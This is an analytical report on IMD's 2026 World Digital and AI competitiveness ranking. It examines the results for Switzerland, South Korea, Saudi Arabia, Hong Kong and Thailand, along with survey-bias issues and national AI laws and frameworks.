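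In IMD's survey, 63.8% of Swiss managers named cybersecurity risks and data leaks as an obstacle to using AI on a large scale, compared with an average of 47.6% across all economies. Only Malaysia had a higher share, at 66.1%. If about a hundred Swiss managers answered, the standard error is around five percentage points, so the difference from the average is probably real, but the difference from Malaysia is within sampling error. Swiss managers may be more concerned about security partly because banks and drug companies, which are prominent in the Swiss economy, hold a lot of sensitive data. Some managers also complained in written comments that top management and boards were not committed enough.

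### Swiss AI law in late 2026

Switzerland's low ranks on AI law partly result from a deliberate choice. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. It chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and to amend existing laws, sector by sector where possible. It gave its departments until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation.

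On that timetable, the new rules could not have been in force when IMD collected its data, and they are unlikely to be in force soon. After the consultation, a bill must pass both chambers of parliament, and opponents can then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

Switzerland still regulates AI through general laws such as its data protection act, which applies to AI as it does to any other processing of personal data. But if IMD counts only laws that deal specifically with AI, Switzerland gets no credit for these. The four European economies ahead of it are all EU members subject to the AI Act, which may help them on this indicator if IMD counts EU law.

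Whether 37th place for AI laws is a weakness therefore depends on one's view of regulation. A supporter of the Federal Council's approach could call it caution, since early laws on a fast-changing technology may soon be out of date. Switzerland's 28th place on adoption is harder to defend, because one argument for having few AI rules is that companies and public bodies can then adopt the technology faster. Switzerland has no general AI law, so its result doesn't support that argument, though one country can't settle it.

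IMD's emphasis was different a year earlier, when its *Switzerland leads 69 nations in digital competitiveness* (2025) named trade fragmentation, the splitting of world trade into rival blocs, as the threat to the country's first place. The introduction to *The quality and availability of digital talent clearly outperform those of other countries*, an interview with Arturo Bris on kmu.admin.ch, the Swiss government's website for small businesses, attributes Switzerland's lead to good framework conditions, openness to digital technology and companies' ability to adapt.

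IMD still regards talent and the technological framework as the basis of Swiss competitiveness. The earlier praise for companies' adaptability is less convincing now, but it was reasonable at the time, since Switzerland ranked fifth for efficiency in 2025 even in the recalculated figures. A company can adapt quickly in general and still be slow to adopt AI, and the old ranking gave much less weight to that difference.

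## South Korea: third in technology, 27th in governance

South Korea ranks tenth, one place behind Switzerland, but has almost the opposite profile. It ranks sixth for AI adoption, where Switzerland is 28th, and 33rd for its general regulatory framework, where Switzerland is first.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the result on 11 November. The country ranks fourth among the 32 economies with more than 20 million people, behind the United States, Canada and China, according to the Herald Business report *韓 디지털·AI 경쟁력, 70개국 중 10위…인구 2천만 이상 국가 중엔 4위* (박, 2026). It ranks third of 15 in the Asia-Pacific region, according to ZDNet Korea's 박, who also gives its rank on every factor and sub-factor. The recalculated 2025 ranks are in brackets.

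| Factor | Rank | Sub-factors |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure | 3 (7) | Technological framework 11 (10); capital and AI investment 22 (30); research infrastructure 3 (3) |
| Efficiency | 3 (13) | Practices 13 (25); business agility 3 (16); AI adoption 6 (16) |
| Values | 16 (19) | Cybersecurity and AI ethics 20 (14); trust 21 (19); societal attitudes 19 (22) |
| Workforce development | 20 (24) | Talent 51 (55); education and training 7 (10); AI readiness 15 (17) |
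| Governance | 27 (34) | Regulatory framework 33 (44); digital and AI governance 28 (12); public leadership 19 (32) |

South Korea fell in cybersecurity and AI ethics, the third sub-factor in Values. A likely reason is that data breaches in 2025 at SK Telecom, its largest mobile operator, and Coupang, its largest online retailer, each exposed data on more than 20 million customers.

### The best and worst indicators

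Korean reports give the country's rank on 15 of the 88 indicators, three for each factor. The last column below, which shows whether each indicator is a survey question or a statistic, is partly inferred. IMD identifies company agility as a survey question, and its earlier editions classify most of the other older indicators, but some of the new ones could be either.

| Indicator | Rank | Kind of data |
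|---|---|---|
| Core government systems (new) | 1 | Hard |
| Research and development spending, % of GDP | 1 | Hard |
| AI papers | 8 | Hard |
| AI adoption index (new) | 8 | Probably hard |
| AI readiness index (new) | 8 | Probably hard |
| Public trust in AI (new) | 10 | Unclear |
| AI education index (new) | 12 | Probably hard |
| Carrying out the national AI strategy (new) | 18 | Unclear |
| Agility of companies | 20 | Survey |
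| Companies' understanding of AI security risks (new) | 25 | Probably survey |
| Flexibility and adaptability of people | 26 | Survey |
| AI policies passed into law | 30 | Hard |
| Public-private partnerships for technology | 35 | Survey |
| Availability of venture capital | 35 | Survey |
| Attracting highly skilled foreign staff | 44 | Survey |

Both of South Korea's first places are in hard data, and the three lowest ranks are all in survey data. Its 44th place for foreign staff is probably not its worst result among the 88 indicators. It ranks 51st in the talent sub-factor, so other talent indicators are likely to be lower still, and the ministry had little reason to list them in an announcement of good news.

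South Korea ranks about tenth on average on the seven indicators that are, or probably are, based on hard data, and about 31st on the six based on surveys. Some of that gap may be real, since a country can spend heavily on research while its managers struggle to raise venture capital. But Korean managers may also rate their country more harshly than managers elsewhere rate theirs, and IMD's published method does not correct for this.

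### How two third places and a 27th make tenth

IMD averages the factor scores, but the Korean reports give only ranks. The scores can still be roughly estimated by assuming that each factor's scores follow a bell curve across the 70 economies. Each rank then corresponds to a number of standard deviations from the mean.

| Factor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure | 1.32 | 1.80 |
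| Efficiency | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| Values | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Workforce development | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Governance | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.67 | 1.05 |

The rank that an average of 1.05 would give depends on how closely the factors move together. If the correlation between any two factors is 0.8, the averages of all economies have a standard deviation of √((1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5), or 0.92. South Korea's average is then 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. About one economy in eight would score higher, so South Korea would rank about ninth. The same calculation gives 17th for 2025. The actual ranks were tenth and 18th, a closer match than expected from such a crude model.

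South Korea ranks tenth overall, although its ranks on the five factors average 13.8. Few economies are near the top on every factor, and an average of 13.8 is better than that of most economies. Scores are also more spread out at the top than in the middle. In this model, the 24 places from third to 27th span 1.49 standard deviations, while the next 24 span only 0.90.

South Korea's governance rank of 27th out of 70 is still above average, so governance adds to its overall score, though less than the other factors do. If South Korea were third in governance too, it would rank about fifth overall in the model. If it were 50th, it would still rank about 12th. An economy can therefore stay near the top ten with quite poor governance by IMD's measure.

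South Korea ranked third in technology, although its ranks of 11th, 22nd and third within that factor would usually combine to something like seventh. Its score on research infrastructure, where it ranked third, is therefore probably much further above the average than a third-place score usually is. South Korea spends about 5% of GDP on research and development, a share few economies come close to.

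### What drove the rise

In the model, efficiency accounts for nearly half of South Korea's improvement since the recalculated 2025 ranking, and technology for another quarter. Within efficiency, the biggest jump was in business agility.

Much of this seems to reflect a change in survey respondents' mood. South Korea rose on all five of the survey indicators above that have ranks for both years, by an average of 17 places. Company agility rose from 46th to 20th and public-private partnerships from 59th to 35th. Only two hard indicators have ranks for both years. Research spending stayed first, and AI policies passed into law rose from 32nd to 30th. Research infrastructure and the technological framework, two sub-factors that probably rest mostly on statistics, hardly moved.

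Managers had good reason to be gloomy in early 2025. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law in December 2024, parliament impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. If IMD surveyed managers at the same time of year as in 2026, they answered during that crisis. The overall ranks fit this explanation, since the eight-place rise mostly returns South Korea to its 2024 rank. ETNews reported that the country also rose from 27th to 21st in IMD's World Competitiveness Ranking in June, and that ranking covers AI far less.

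The new indicators probably helped South Korea as well. It averages about 12th on the seven marked as new and 25th on the other eight. The same change of method probably hurt Switzerland.

Other evidence suggests that AI use in South Korea did grow. MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026) summarises a ministry statement on Stanford's AI Index, which said that South Korea had the world's biggest rise in AI adoption and came third for notable AI models released in 2025, behind the United States and China. Stanford's figures don't depend on IMD's survey of managers, so they are useful support for South Korea's sixth place on adoption, although the ministry chose which figures to highlight.

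### What is in the governance factor

IMD's public method page does not list the 88 indicators. If governance has a proportional share, it has about 18 of them, and six appear in reports from South Korea and Switzerland. The assignment of those six to the three sub-factors is a best guess.

| Sub-factor | Known indicators | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | Protection of intellectual property | Survey |
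| | Laws on scientific research | Survey |
| Digital and AI governance | AI policies passed into law | Hard |
| | Regulatory framework for AI | Probably survey |
| Public leadership | Core government systems | Hard |
| | Public-private partnerships for technology | Survey |

The first sub-factor mostly measures whether general law suits business. In the 2018 edition of the old ranking, four of the six indicators under the same heading were survey questions. At that year's survey weight of 0.75, managers' opinions made up 60% of the sub-factor. An economy can do well on the current sub-factor without an AI law. Switzerland has none and is first, and Xinhua reports that Hong Kong, which also has none, is in the top ten.

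South Korea ranks first on core government systems, which is almost certainly the World Bank index of that name. The index covers things like a shared government cloud and standards that let ministries exchange data. First place is believable, because the OECD's *Digital Government Review* calls South Korea a global leader in digital government and attributes this to decades of investment and centralised governance.

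But this kind of index measures which systems a government has much more than how well they withstand failures. In September 2025, a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 South Korean government systems, some of them for weeks. Officials had concentrated many services in one place without adequate backups. An assessment of digital governance that gave much weight to resilience is unlikely to have ranked South Korea first a year later.

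### The AI Basic Act

South Korea is one of the few countries with a general AI law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, the government promulgated it in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Part of it is industrial policy, such as support for data centres and a national AI plan every three years. The rest sets duties for companies:

- Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI used in areas like health care, hiring and lending. They must label generated content, and realistic fakes must be clearly recognisable.
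- Providers of high-impact AI need a risk-management plan, human oversight, and records of what they have done to keep the system safe. They must also be able to explain its results as far as is technically possible.
- Developers of very large systems, trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way of responding to safety incidents.
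- Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, whereas the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in December 2026 the Act is in force but the ministry is not yet issuing fines.

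#### Whether the ranking registers it

The Act should count toward the indicator on AI policies passed into law, but South Korea ranks only 30th there. That is odd, because it passed 17 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, second in the G20 to the United States with 25, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. If IMD used that count, only the United States could be ahead of South Korea within the G20, and 28 economies outside it would need to have passed more than 17 AI laws each, which is not believable. IMD must be counting something else, perhaps laws passed in a single year or laws relative to population. If it counts a single year, many economies will have passed one law or none, and a tie could easily put South Korea 30th.

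A simple count of laws gives the AI Basic Act the same weight as an amendment that mentions AI in one clause. Other organisations look at what the laws contain, and they place South Korea higher. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, which compares 178 countries, gives South Korea 10 points out of 14 for features such as a risk-based approach and labelling rules. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks policies and practices in 80 countries and has South Korea among its five leaders. It came out before the Act took effect, so its ranking can't reflect how the law has worked.

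The count also has little effect on the overall ranking. In a sub-factor of six equally weighted indicators, it would have about 1.1% of the overall weight. Even a rise from 30th to first on it would probably gain South Korea less than one place overall.

The Act could have a larger effect through managers' opinions. IMD's survey opened within weeks of the law taking effect, when companies were still working out whether their products counted as high-impact. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready. Managers in that position may well rate AI regulation poorly, which would lower the governance score in the law's first year.

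South Korea fell 16 places on digital and AI governance, the only sub-factor on which it lost more than six. The fall coincided with the country's first year under a general AI law, which one would expect to help on this sub-factor. This isn't enough evidence to blame the law, because Switzerland fell even further without passing one.

### Rules, enforcement, opinion or protection from harm

The known indicators mostly measure what businesses think of the rules. Only one, the count of laws, clearly measures whether AI rules exist. This emphasis follows from IMD's assumption that digital transformation happens mainly inside companies. A company deciding where to invest cares whether managers find the rules workable.

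The ranking measures enforcement only indirectly. In its traditional question on intellectual property, IMD asks managers whether the rights are adequately enforced, so their answers partly reflect the work of courts and police. The ranking appears to have no equivalent for AI, such as the number of inspections, fines or orders to withdraw a product. South Korea gets the same credit for its AI law during the period without fines as it would if the ministry were regularly fining companies.

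The six known indicators are even further from measuring protection against serious harm from AI. None of them measures, for example, whether developers must test powerful models for dangerous abilities, whether they must report accidents, or whether an authority can stop a model's release, although some of the unreported indicators might. The AI Basic Act comes closest to this concern in its duties for very large systems, but parliament could delete those duties without changing South Korea's place in a count of laws.

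The Values factor comes a little closer to measuring protection against AI risks. It covers cybersecurity and AI ethics, as well as companies' understanding of AI security risks, where South Korea ranks 25th. But companies can understand a risk without being protected against it.

So a high governance rank is best read as a sign of an orderly, digitally capable state whose rules managers find acceptable. Luxembourg's Chamber of Commerce sees the country's 14th place as evidence of a robust regulatory framework, according to Le Quotidien, but complains that Luxembourg struggles to turn this advantage into use of AI. We can infer little from South Korea's 27th place about whether people there are safer from AI than people in Luxembourg. On paper, South Korea has more specific duties for developers of the largest models than most of the non-EU economies ranked above it.

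### The ministry's response and Korean criticism

Lee Do-gyu, who heads the ministry's ICT policy office, said the rise reflected the country's resilience and the government's commitment to AI. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026) also reports that the ministry credits government policy. Resilience is the better explanation, because much of the rise is a recovery from 2025. Policy may have contributed to the gains in AI adoption, but the ranking can't separate the effect of policy from that of companies adopting AI on their own.

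Lee promised to continue three "megaprojects" and seven "SEED" projects. The megaprojects, announced in June, include AI data centres with a capacity of 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, and the SEED projects cover fields such as small nuclear reactors, quantum technology and aerospace. These plans mostly add to technology and infrastructure, where South Korea already ranks third.

The Korean press welcomed the result but noted the imbalance. 윤 (2026), in *韓 디지털·AI 경쟁력 세계 10위…1년 새 8계단 상승*, an article for Financial News, points to the low ranks for governance and workforce development and concludes that South Korea still needs to reform its institutions and secure talent. The government said in the article that it would work on policy, talent and public trust as well as infrastructure. Less than four weeks earlier, the same reporter had been much more pessimistic. 윤 (2026), in *‘IT 강국’ 흔들리나… 韓, 글로벌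 디지털 경쟁력 평가 줄하락*, described fears that South Korea, used to calling itself an IT powerhouse, was slipping backwards, and cited IMD's 2025 ranking as part of the evidence.

The criticism about talent is better supported than the one about governance. South Korea ranks seventh for education and training but 51st for talent, so it seems to train people well but have trouble attracting or keeping them. The low governance rank is harder to act on. Ministers could raise it by passing more AI laws, improving managers' opinions of the existing ones, or working more closely with companies, but some of these aims conflict.

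## Saudi Arabia: second for awareness of AI cybersecurity risks

Saudi Arabia seems to be the opposite of South Korea, which does better on statistics than in its managers' opinion. Managers in Saudi Arabia gave the country some of the highest marks in the world, and nearly all of its reported results come from those marks.

*السعودية تحتل المرتبة الثانية عالميا في وعي الشركات بمخاطر الأمن السيبراني* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية), gives Saudi Arabia's ranks on three sub-factors and 12 indicators. The country is fifth for AI adoption, eighth for AI readiness and 11th for capital and AI investment. The table compares its indicator ranks with the known ranks of South Korea and Switzerland on what appear to be the same indicators.

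| Indicator | Saudi Arabia | South Korea | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks | 2 | 25 | – |
| Companies' protection of sensitive data in AI systems | 2 | – | – |
| Carrying out the national AI strategy | 4 | 18 | 45 |
| Companies' adoption of AI | 4 | – | – |
| Public access to AI | 4 | – | – |
| Public trust in AI | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| Regulatory framework for AI | 5 | – | 41 |
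| Companies' investment in AI | 5 | – | – |
| AI skills | 7 | – | – |
| Use of AI in cities | 7 | – | 48 |
| Companies' steps against bias in algorithms | 7 | – | 53 |
| Private-sector investment in AI technology | 9 | – | – |

On the five indicators with a Swiss rank, Switzerland averages 44th and Saudi Arabia sixth, yet Switzerland is in the overall top ten and Saudi Arabia is not. Some of this contrast comes from which indicators the articles report, because the Saudi article lists strengths and the Swiss ones focus on weaknesses.

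The article does not give Saudi Arabia's overall rank or its five factor ranks. Other economies hold the first 11 places, so the country can rank no higher than 12th. In the 2025 edition, which used the old method, it was 22nd of 69, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia up 5 places in IMD digital competitiveness ranking* (2025). It ranked 26th for knowledge, 23rd for technology and 19th for future readiness.

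Under the bell-curve model used for South Korea, Saudi Arabia's three reported sub-factor ranks average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If it does as well on the other 12 sub-factors as it did overall in 2025, it would now rank roughly in the high teens. The 12 reported indicators have only about an eighth of the total weight, so Saudi Arabia could be in the top ten on many of them and still rank much lower overall.

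### Which results come from managers

Most of these indicators probably come from IMD's survey, because no statistical office measures how aware companies are of a risk, or how well they deal with biased algorithms, in 70 economies. IMD's public method page does not include the wording of the survey questions.

In June, Saudi Arabia ranked fourth for society's access to AI, fifth for companies' AI investment, fifth for trust in AI and seventh for AI skills in IMD's World Competitiveness Yearbook, which contains the World Competitiveness Ranking, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Arabia rises to 13th globally in IMD competitiveness rankings* (2026). All four ranks are the same in November. The two rankings share some indicators, so IMD very probably used the same survey answers for both. If so, the November results don't independently confirm the June ones.

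The most likely exception is private-sector investment, where Saudi Arabia is ninth, the lowest of the 12 ranks. The World Bank also places the country in the top ten for AI investment, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Saudi Arabia among world's top 10 in AI investment* (2026). IMD may well have used a similar statistic.

### What second place for awareness means

Second place means that managers in Saudi Arabia gave companies there a higher average mark for awareness than managers in 68 other economies gave theirs. It does not mean that Saudi companies prevented more attacks or lost less data. The two second places reflect managers' belief that companies have made progress in dealing with the risks of new technology, so الاقتصادية goes too far when it concludes that they reflect actual progress.

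Managers know their own company fairly well, a few suppliers and competitors less well, and the rest of the economy mainly from the news, so their rating of "companies" is a general impression. Such impressions can be accurate, and a hundred are more reliable than one, but they can also be wrong in the same direction.

Awareness is also a weak guide to protection. In a survey reported in Dawn's *AI, geopolitics and online fraud reshaping cyber risk landscape* (2026), 94% of leaders expected AI to be the most consequential force in cybersecurity in 2026, but only 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI, up from 37%. If awareness is high nearly everywhere, the differences between economies may also be small, and IMD's standardisation gives scores the same spread whether the underlying differences are small or large.

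Experience of attacks could even lower the mark. South Korea ranks 25th for awareness, the year after its two huge data breaches. Korean managers have presumably thought about security more since then, but someone who has just watched a large company fail to protect its data is likely to give companies a lower score than someone who hasn't. Swiss managers are among the most likely in the world to call cybersecurity an obstacle to AI, which is arguably a sign of awareness too.

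### Do managers in different countries use the same standard?

The main problem with comparing survey results across economies is that IMD gives managers no common example of what deserves a 4 out of 6. Managers in Riyadh and Zurich may therefore use different standards.

Researchers have known of this problem for decades. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) gives an example in which respondents in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years and Chinese voters had no such power.

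The researchers then used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom all respondents rate on the same scale. One described a man without clean drinking water who cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below his. Once the researchers corrected for how people in each country had rated the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

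IMD could do the same for AI. It could describe an imaginary company that bans staff from entering customer records into public chatbots but never checks whether they obey, and ask all managers to rate it. Suppose managers in one economy give both this company and their own economy's companies a 5, while managers in another give it a 3 and their own economy's companies a 4. The second group rates its own companies lower than the first group does, but places them above the imaginary one, so the second economy is probably ahead. This would make the questionnaire longer and might reduce the number of replies.

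Steven Heine and colleagues (2002) studied a related problem in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*. People usually judge themselves against those around them, so ordinary ratings hid differences between Japanese and Canadians that specialists on the two cultures expected to find. The differences appeared when people familiar with both cultures compared themselves explicitly with one or the other. Neither study was about executives or AI, but both problems probably affect executives too.

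Managers in Saudi Arabia may compare the present with the recent past. A manager who has watched government services move online within a few years has good reason to be impressed, and may give a 5 for progress where a Swiss manager with high expectations would give a 3. But the Saudi private sector employs many foreigners, who can also take part in the survey. Managers who have worked in London or Mumbai bring other standards, which should reduce the problem somewhat.

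#### Politically sensitive answers

Managers also judge the government in some questions. Marcus Tannenberg's *The Autocratic Bias* (2022) used African survey data on who respondents thought was behind the survey. In the more autocratic countries, those who thought it was the government gave more favourable answers about trust in institutions, approval of leaders and corruption.

This is relevant to Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy where courts have imprisoned people for critical posts online. IMD's partner institute there is a government body, and Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Advances to 13th Globally, 3rd Among G20 Economies* (2026) says the Saudi Competitiveness and Business Center closely monitors IMD's yearbook with other government entities. A cautious manager might hesitate to give the national AI strategy a 2, even though replies are confidential. Rating companies' awareness of cybersecurity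 risks is much less sensitive, so this concern applies more to the country's fourth and fifth places for strategy and regulation than to its second place for awareness.

Even more surprisingly, IMD's yearbook ranks Saudi Arabia third in the world for the transparency of government policy, according to Ajel. But international comparisons of budget documents, which check what governments publish, have put the country well below average.

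#### How much a generous standard could matter

Suppose managers in Saudi Arabia rate the same conditions 0.3 points higher than managers elsewhere would, and economies' average marks on a question have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The extra 0.3 points would be 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move an economy that deserves 12th place on the question up to fourth or fifth.

If the managers were equally generous on every question, the overall average would rise by only 0.2 standard deviations, because survey data have a third of the weight. That would still lift an economy ranked in the high teens by about five places. Surveying more managers would reduce random error but not a shared habit of marking generously.

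There is some indirect evidence of such a gap. In June, Saudi Arabia ranked fourth for attitudes and values and ninth for management practices, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia advances to 13th rank in 2026 World Competitiveness Yearbook* (2026). Earlier editions of the yearbook based both sub-factors almost entirely on survey questions. IMD (2026) ranked the country only 28th for infrastructure, which covers education, science and health and depends much more on statistics. Part of this difference in rank must be real, because a country can change its business culture faster than it can build research universities.

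Saudi Arabia also does very well on some statistics. It ranks first of 159 economies in the 2026 ICT Development Index, which measures internet and phone connectivity, according to CST's *For two constative years, Saudi Arabia Ranked 1st Globally* (2026). So generous marking can't explain every high Saudi rank.

#### Why IMD uses opinions anyway

IMD uses statistics to measure what can be quantified and a survey of executives to measure qualitative matters. It accurately describes the survey results as competitiveness "as it can be perceived", and the newspapers that leave out this description are more at fault than IMD.

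Perceptions also affect decisions. A bank whose managers believe that companies protect sensitive data is more likely to share data with a supplier of AI tools, whether or not the belief is correct. This effect and the lag in official statistics are good reasons to publish the answers, but weaker reasons to rank 70 economies by them without correcting for different standards.

### AI adoption: the statistics mostly agree

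Adoption is the easiest Saudi result to check, because the General Authority for Statistics, the national statistics office, surveys establishments about it. According to الاقتصادية, 33.1% of establishments used AI in 2025, up from 27.6% at the end of 2024. The increase is 5.5 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms, which the newspaper calls a 20% jump. Use rose in all 18 branches of the economy, not only in technology and telecommunications.

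Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, publishes similar figures for enterprises with at least ten employees:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 27.6% | 33.1% |
| Sweden | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| European Union | 13.5% | 20.0% |

On these figures, Saudi Arabia is far above the EU average and close to the leading European countries. It was level with Denmark in 2024, but Denmark gained more than twice as many percentage points the following year. Finland, at 37.8% in 2025, was also ahead. Fourth place for companies' adoption of AI is therefore possible but optimistic, since three EU members had higher shares, even before counting places like Singapore and the United States. A rank in the top 15 or so seems well supported.

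The figures are not fully comparable, though. An establishment is usually a single place of business, while an enterprise can have many. Eurostat leaves out very small firms, which use AI less, and some sectors, such as finance, which use it more. The size of the firms included can change the result a lot. In Singapore, 14.5% of small and medium-sized companies used AI in 2024, compared with 62.5% of larger ones.

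These statistics also measure how many businesses use AI, but not how much they use it. A Saudi establishment counts as a user if it has one AI application, whether that is a chatbot on its website or a system that plans all its deliveries. A manager's opinion might add information here, because he can consider how much businesses use AI.

### Cybersecurity: strong rules, little evidence on results

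Saudi companies probably take cybersecurity seriously. In 2012 the Shamoon virus wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, in one of the most destructive cyberattacks on a business until then. The government set up a National Cybersecurity Authority in 2017, which since 2018 has set minimum security controls for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The central bank has its own rules for banks. A general data protection law has been fully enforceable since September 2024, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) for most violations.

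The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rates these arrangements as strong, placing Saudi Arabia in the highest of five tiers in its 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index. The index covers countries' laws, technical capabilities, organisation, training and international cooperation. Governments answer a questionnaire and supply documents, which the agency checks.

But 46 countries were in that tier, so the index supports a high rank for Saudi Arabia but not second place specifically. It also assesses what governments have set up, which is little evidence of whether an ordinary company protects the data it feeds into AI systems. No documented measure of that seems to exist for 70 economies. A useful one might count the companies that restrict which data employees may enter into AI tools, and those that have had an outsider test the restrictions.

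IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) measures results instead of rules, and gives a less favourable picture. Breaches at the organisations it studied in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cost an average of $7.29 million, second only to the United States and well above the world average of $4.44 million. A ranking by damage might therefore look very different. But the figures are weak evidence of poor protection, because the cost of a breach also depends on the size of the company and the value of its data, and the Gulf sample includes rich targets.

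The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority has also celebrated a leading position on cybersecurity in IMD's June yearbook for the third year in a row, according to Ground News' *Saudi Arabia climbs to 13th globally, third among G20* (2026). That position is not independent support for the November result, because the yearbook indicator was, in past editions, a survey question on whether companies deal with cybersecurity adequately. It comes from the same kind of respondent and has the same weaknesses.

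### The national AI strategy

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency founded in 2019, launched the National Strategy for Data and AI in October 2020. The strategy covers skills, regulation, investment, research and the wider business environment, and it gives priority to education, energy, government, health care and transport. Its main targets for 2030 are:

- a place among the top 15 countries in AI
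- more than 20,000 specialists in data and AI
- about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment in the field
- more than 300 start-ups

The strategy has three stages. The government was to meet urgent national needs first, build advantages in selected fields by 2025, and compete internationally by 2030.

Numerical targets like these make it possible to check whether the government is carrying out its strategy without asking managers. Saudi Arabia can already claim to have met the first target on one measure, the Global AI Index, where it ranks 14th according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT, 2026). For the other targets, the government could publish yearly figures for specialists, investment and start-ups, which outsiders could check.

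There are also concrete signs of progress in government. MCIT, citing a World Bank study, reports that SDAIA runs a platform that lets more than 60 government entities combine their data while each keeps its own records. A hospital and an insurance agency, for example, could use each other's information without copying everything into one central database. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia moves from AI investment to implementation* (2026) describes a wider shift in attention towards using AI, after years of spending on data centres and cloud services. Industry leaders in the article say that access to the technology is no longer the biggest challenge.

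Fourth place for carrying out the strategy is therefore plausible, but the results are hard to compare across countries because each government is judged against its own plan. A government that carries out all of a modest plan may be rated higher than one that does more but falls short of a very ambitious plan. Switzerland may rank 45th partly because Swiss managers could not name a national AI strategy to rate.

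Publicity may also have helped. In March, in the middle of IMD's survey period, the Saudi cabinet declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence". IMD has no indicator for publicity, but news coverage can affect the ranking by influencing managers' survey answers.

### The 2026 risk framework

In September 2026, SDAIA introduced a National AI Risk Management Framework for government agencies and companies. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) reports that the framework sets out a single method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. These four steps closely resemble those in international risk management standards.

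A bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions would first identify what could go wrong, for instance that the agent reveals one customer's balance to another. Then it would assess how likely this is and how much harm it would do. To treat the risk, the bank could limit the agent to the records of the customer who has logged in, require an employee to approve unusual requests, or drop the project. Monitoring means checking that the limits work and repeating the assessment when the bank changes the model or gives the agent new powers.

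With a common method, a ministry can compare two suppliers' risk assessments because both use the same steps and terms, and a small company doesn't have to invent a procedure. Whether the method makes AI safer depends on how well organisations carry out each step and whether anyone checks. A company can fill in every form and still underestimate a risk, particularly with autonomous agents, whose mistakes are hard to list in advance.

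SDAIA launched the framework five months after IMD's survey closed, so it cannot have affected the Saudi ranks for awareness, data protection or AI regulation. The 2027 survey will be the first in which managers can take the framework into account.

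## Hong Kong and Thailand: the factor results behind an overall rank

Hong Kong ranks 11th in the WDAIR and Thailand 43rd, and both have very uneven profiles. Thailand's ranks come from the Thailand Management Association's release, of which newswit's *TMA เปิดผล "WDAIR 2026"* (2026) has the fullest copy. Hong Kong's government published only its top-ten places, so the lower ranks come from *香港數碼及 AI 排名全球第 11 效率升至第 5 治理跌至第 34* (森焱, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

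| Factor or sub-factor | Hong Kong | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 34 | 55 |
| – Regulatory framework | 8 | 50 |
| – Digital and AI governance | 50 | 55 |
| – Public leadership | – | 59 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 10 | 23 |
| – Technological framework | 1 | 24 |
| – Capital and AI investment | – | 12 |
| – Research infrastructure | – | 32 |
| Efficiency | 5 | 31 |
| – Practices | 1 | 24 |
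| – Business agility | – | 48 |
| – AI adoption | – | 26 |
| Workforce development | 2 | 39 |
| – Talent | 5 | 35 |
| – Education and training | 1 | 33 |
| – AI readiness | – | 43 |
| Values | 21 | 47 |
| – Cybersecurity and AI ethics | – | 58 |
| – Societal attitudes | 6 | 44 |
| – Trust | – | 46 |

The dashes probably all mean 11th place or lower, since the government seems to have listed every sub-factor in which Hong Kong ranked in the top ten.

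### Why Hong Kong missed the top ten

Hong Kong's weakest factors are governance (34th) and values (21st). In the bell-curve model used for South Korea, Hong Kong is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean in workforce development, 1.52 in efficiency, 1.10 in technology and infrastructure, 0.55 in values and 0.05 in governance. The average is 1.05, the same as South Korea's, which fits the two economies' adjacent overall ranks of 10th and 11th.

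Governance alone is enough to explain the result. In the recalculated 2025 ranking, Hong Kong was 17th for governance and ninth overall. If it had also ranked 17th for governance in 2026, with its other results unchanged, it would have come about seventh overall in the model.

The close match also makes the two low ranks more credible. No other report gives them, and software may have written 森焱's article. The byline links to an account called "n8nflow", and n8n is a tool for automating such work. But if the governance rank were wrong by 20 places, Hong Kong's average would fit 11th place much less closely.

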